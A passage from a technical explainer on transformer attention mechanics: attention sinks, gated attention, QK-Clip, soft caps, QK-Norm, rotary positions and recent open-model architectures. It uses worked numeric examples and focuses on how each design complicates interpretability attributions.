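Because b has no value vector, its attention weight adds nothing to the output. The weights on real positions sum to less than 1, so recomputing them without b overstates them.

The AI company MiniMax tried this design and reports mixed results in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). In some heads the learned sink took most of the spare attention, while in others the first token remained the main sink. MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design, partly for this reason and partly because it added complexity. The results may have been mixed because b is the same for every query, whereas a query can raise or lower the first token's logit.

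### Gated attention

A gate after the attention step gives a head a more direct way to write nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested many versions at Alibaba's Qwen team. Their preferred one multiplies each number in a head's output by a gate value between 0 and 1:

gated output = (Σ_j a_ij v_j) ⊙ g_i, where g_i = sigmoid(W_g x_i)

Here x_i is the normalised stream at the query position. They trained 15-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens and measured the share of attention on the first token, averaged over layers. The last column shows the largest activation in the residual stream, also averaged over layers.

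| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One value per number in each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same values for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

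In layer 21, the share of attention on the first token fell from 83% to 4%. The lower rows are good evidence that sinks serve mainly to switch heads off, because the first token keeps much of its attention if the gate can't close, can't respond to the query or can't differ between heads. The row for value vectors is also some evidence against the theory that huge activations cause sinks, because most of those activations disappeared while much of the sink remained.

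For an analyst, a gate means that the attention weight no longer determines how much the head writes. With one value per head and an average gate of 0.172, a weight of 0.9 typically passes on about 0.15 of the value vector. The contribution of position j to the logit of token y becomes

φ_j = a_ij u_y · W_O (g_i ⊙ v_j)

A gate that scales each component separately can even reverse the sign of φ_j. Suppose the value vector is (1, 3), and W_O and the unembedding row together contribute 2 logits per unit of the first component and −1 per unit of the second. Without a gate, the position contributes 2 − 3 = −1. With gate values of 0.8 and 0.1, it contributes 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. The attribution stays exact if one freezes g_i at its value on the prompt, as with attention weights. But an OV circuit table computed from W_O and W_V alone no longer fully describes what the head writes, because the matrix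 between the residual stream and the output now varies with the query.

### Attention logits that grow during training

Sinks concern the gaps between attention logits. Their absolute size has also caused trouble, mainly for the people who train the models. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tracks the highest attention logit of each head in a batch:

S_max = max over i, j of q_i · k_j / √d_head

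Moonshot uses Muon, an optimiser (a rule that turns gradients into weight changes). In a test model with 53 billion parameters, S_max quickly passed 1,000. Logits that large often come with sudden jumps in the loss. The input to each attention layer is normalised, so the growth has to come from W_Q and W_K, which are both used to compute the logit. Moonshot saw this growth more often with Muon than with the common optimiser AdamW, and suspects that Muon's updates more often reinforce directions in which the weights are already large.

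The remedy, QK-Clip, acts after each training step on any head whose S_max exceeds a threshold τ:

γ = τ / S_max
W_Q ← √γ W_Q
W_K ← √γ W_K

If S_max is 400 and τ is 100, γ is 0.25. Both matrices shrink by half, and every attention logit in the head falls to a quarter of its value. A gap of 8 between two positions becomes a gap of 2, so the odds between them drop from about 3,000:1 to 7.4:1.

For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, Moonshot set τ to 100. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of heads triggered the clip at least once. After that, every head's S_max fell below 100 and the clip no longer applied. The training loss had no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens. In a comparison of two smaller models, a stricter threshold of 30 barely changed the loss. This shows that clipping does little harm, but not that it prevented instability in the large run.

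Attention logits from the finished model need no correction for QK-Clip, because the clip's effect is already in the weights. QK-Clip does affect comparisons between checkpoints from the same training run, because it can suddenly shrink a head's logits without changing the directions the head compares.

A very large attention logit doesn't necessarily mean that a head works unusually. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 26 to 28 heads above 100. These were sink heads, and the large values came from bias vectors that the model adds to its queries and keys. Part of such a logit can be the same at many positions and cancel in the softmax. Logits this large should be recomputed in 32-bit arithmetic, because bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only multiples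 of 32 near 4,800.

### Drift in the output logits

Wortsman and colleagues (2023) studied the growth of attention logits together with a second instability, in which the output logits drift away from the log probabilities. They found that both also occur in small models when the learning rate is high, which makes them cheaper to study. The second follows from

log p_t = z_t − log Z, where Z = Σ_m exp(z_m)

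Training on next-token prediction constrains only the probabilities p_t, so all the output logits can drift together, and log Z with them. The raw logit of " Rome" might then collapse across checkpoints even though the predictions haven't changed. Taking the difference between two logits removes this drift.

The z-loss, a common addition to the training loss, is a small penalty proportional to (log Z)², where Z is the denominator of the output softmax. If it keeps log Z near zero, each output logit is close to the token's log probability, and raw logits become easier to compare between prompts. An analyst can check whether log Z is near zero by computing it on those prompts.

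### Soft caps

Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024, limits both kinds of logit with a scaled tanh function:

capped logit = c × tanh(raw logit / c)

The cap c is 50 for attention logits and 30 for output logits. Small logits pass through almost unchanged (an attention logit of 10 becomes 9.87), while large ones level off just below the cap.

Contributions to an output logit add up only before the cap is applied. Suppose two components each add 20 to a logit and nothing else contributes. The raw logit is 40, and the capped one is 26.1. Either component alone would give a capped logit of 17.5, and twice that is 35.0. Removing one component lowers the capped logit by only 8.6, which would look like self-repair in an ablation experiment even though no later layer has compensated.

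The cap also breaks the rule that a constant shared by all logits has no effect:

| Raw logits | Capped logits | Gap after the cap | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 17.48 and 16.11 | 1.37 | 3.9:1 |
| 30 and 28 | 22.85 and 21.96 | 0.88 | 2.4:1 |

A component that adds 10 to every token's logit therefore makes this model less confident, even though its attribution score for the raw logit difference is zero. The cap never changes the order of the tokens, so raw logits are enough to explain why one token beat another. To explain a probability, one can multiply each contribution to the raw difference by the ratio of the capped difference to the raw difference, which is 0.69 in the first row. The results sum to the capped difference, but the ratio holds only for that pair of tokens on that prompt.

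Moonshot objects to soft caps on attention logits because the product of query and key can still grow without limit before the cap is applied. A soft cap of 50, for example, turns raw logits of 100 and 200 into 48.2 and almost 50, so a gap of 100 shrinks to 1.8. The raw logits would therefore greatly exaggerate how much more attention the head gives one position than the other.

### Normalised queries and keys

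Gemma 3 replaced the cap on attention logits with query-key normalisation, or QK-Norm. The model divides each query and each key by its root mean square and usually multiplies the result by a learned vector g:

q̂_i = g_q ⊙ q_i / rms(q_i)
k̂_j = g_k ⊙ k_j / rms(k_j)

Without the learned vectors, the normalised query q̂ and key k̂ both have length √d_head, so their scaled dot product can't exceed √d_head, which is about 11.3 for a head with 128 dimensions. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) used this kind of normalisation and tracked the highest attention logit, which ruled out runaway logit growth as an explanation for the difference it found between the two optimisers.

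To expand such a logit into pairs of features, one fixes both root mean squares at their values on the prompt, as with the normalisation before the query and key matrices. If both normalisations use RMSNorm and the queries and keys have no biases, the scale from the first normalisation cancels, because it multiplies q_i and rms(q_i) by the same factor.

The two remaining scales affect attention differently. All the logits of one query share rms(q_i), so changing it can sharpen or flatten the attention weights but can't reorder them. Each key has its own scale, which can change the order. Suppose two keys point exactly along the query, with lengths of 4 and 3. The longer key has the higher logit before normalisation, and the two tie afterwards. If the first key also had a component of length 3 at right angles to the query, its total length would be 5. Its normalised component along the query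 would then be 0.8 times the second key's, so the second key would get more attention. The added component has a dot product of zero with the query, so a QK attribution with frozen scales attributes none of the change to it. Recomputing the logits without that component, and with the scale recalculated, would show its effect.

### Rotary positions

Most open models encode position by rotation. The model treats a query or key as a list of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position in the text. Rotating both vectors leaves only the difference between the angles in the dot product:

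s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j / √d_head

R_(j−i) is the rotation for the distance between the two positions, so the QK circuit is a family of matrices, one for each distance. As Kamath and colleagues note, the attention logit then depends on positional information that isn't in the residual stream.

If one pair of numbers is (2, 0) in the query and (3, 0) in the key, and it rotates by 1 radian per token, it contributes 6 to the dot product at distance 0, 3.2 at distance 1 and −5.9 at distance 3. A pair with the same values that rotates by 0.001 radians per token contributes 6.0 at all three distances and falls to 3.2 only at distance 1,000. If the interaction between two features depends on the fast-rotating pairs, it can therefore change sign when the words move a few tokens apart. Any table of feature interactions computed from the weights has to include the distance it applies to.

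Developers also change the rotation speeds to let a model handle longer texts. Qiu and colleagues raised the constant that determines these speeds from 10,000 to 1 million, then continued training. In a head with 128 dimensions, the slowest pair of dimensions would then take about 5 million tokens to make one full turn, up from about 54,000. A table made before such a change no longer applies.

### What open models use in late 2026

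Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, summarises the designs of open models on short cards. Of the 23 models dated October or November 2026, 13 have gated attention, nine normalise queries and keys, and nine have some attention layers with no positional encoding. The real numbers may be higher, because the cards don't list every detail. Only one card mentions learned sinks and only one mentions a cap on the output logits. These are some of the designs, with a dash where the card is silent:

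| Model | Gated attention | QK-Norm | Positional encoding | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | – | None | Sparse attention |
| Tencent Hy4 | Yes | – | – | Sparse attention |
| Meta, 816 billion parameters | Yes | Yes, without learned scale | Rotary in local layers, none in global ones | – |
| Text-only model, 501 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Rotary in local layers, none in global ones | Output logits capped at 30 |
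| Recursive, 40 billion parameters | – | Yes | Rotary in local layers, none in global ones | Learned sinks |

Local layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, while global layers can attend to the whole text. In a global layer without rotary position embeddings, the same QK matrix applies at every distance between tokens, so the algebra for the original transformer applies more directly there than in many models of 2024. Analysts will now most often need to correct for gates and QK-Norm.

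These methods apply to only 24 of the 93 layers listed in the model card for *Kimi K3*, the ones that use gated softmax attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that updates a running memory and has no softmax over positions. Those layers have no attention weights that sum to 1, so they have no sink to correct for and no softmax logits to decompose.

The November update, K3.1 Pro, replaced full attention with sparse attention in the 24 layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query. A position outside the selection gets no attention, however well its key matches the query. Attention logits therefore explain only how attention is divided among the selected positions, which depend on the indexer's scores.

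Kimi K3 also changes how layer outputs reach the output logits. Its attention residuals combine the outputs of earlier groups of layers using weights that the model computes from the input, whereas an ordinary residual stream adds every output with a weight of 1. Direct logit attribution can still split the final state on one prompt if it also holds these weights fixed. But a component's score then depends partly on how much weight later layers gave its group, and the score alone doesn't explain that weight.
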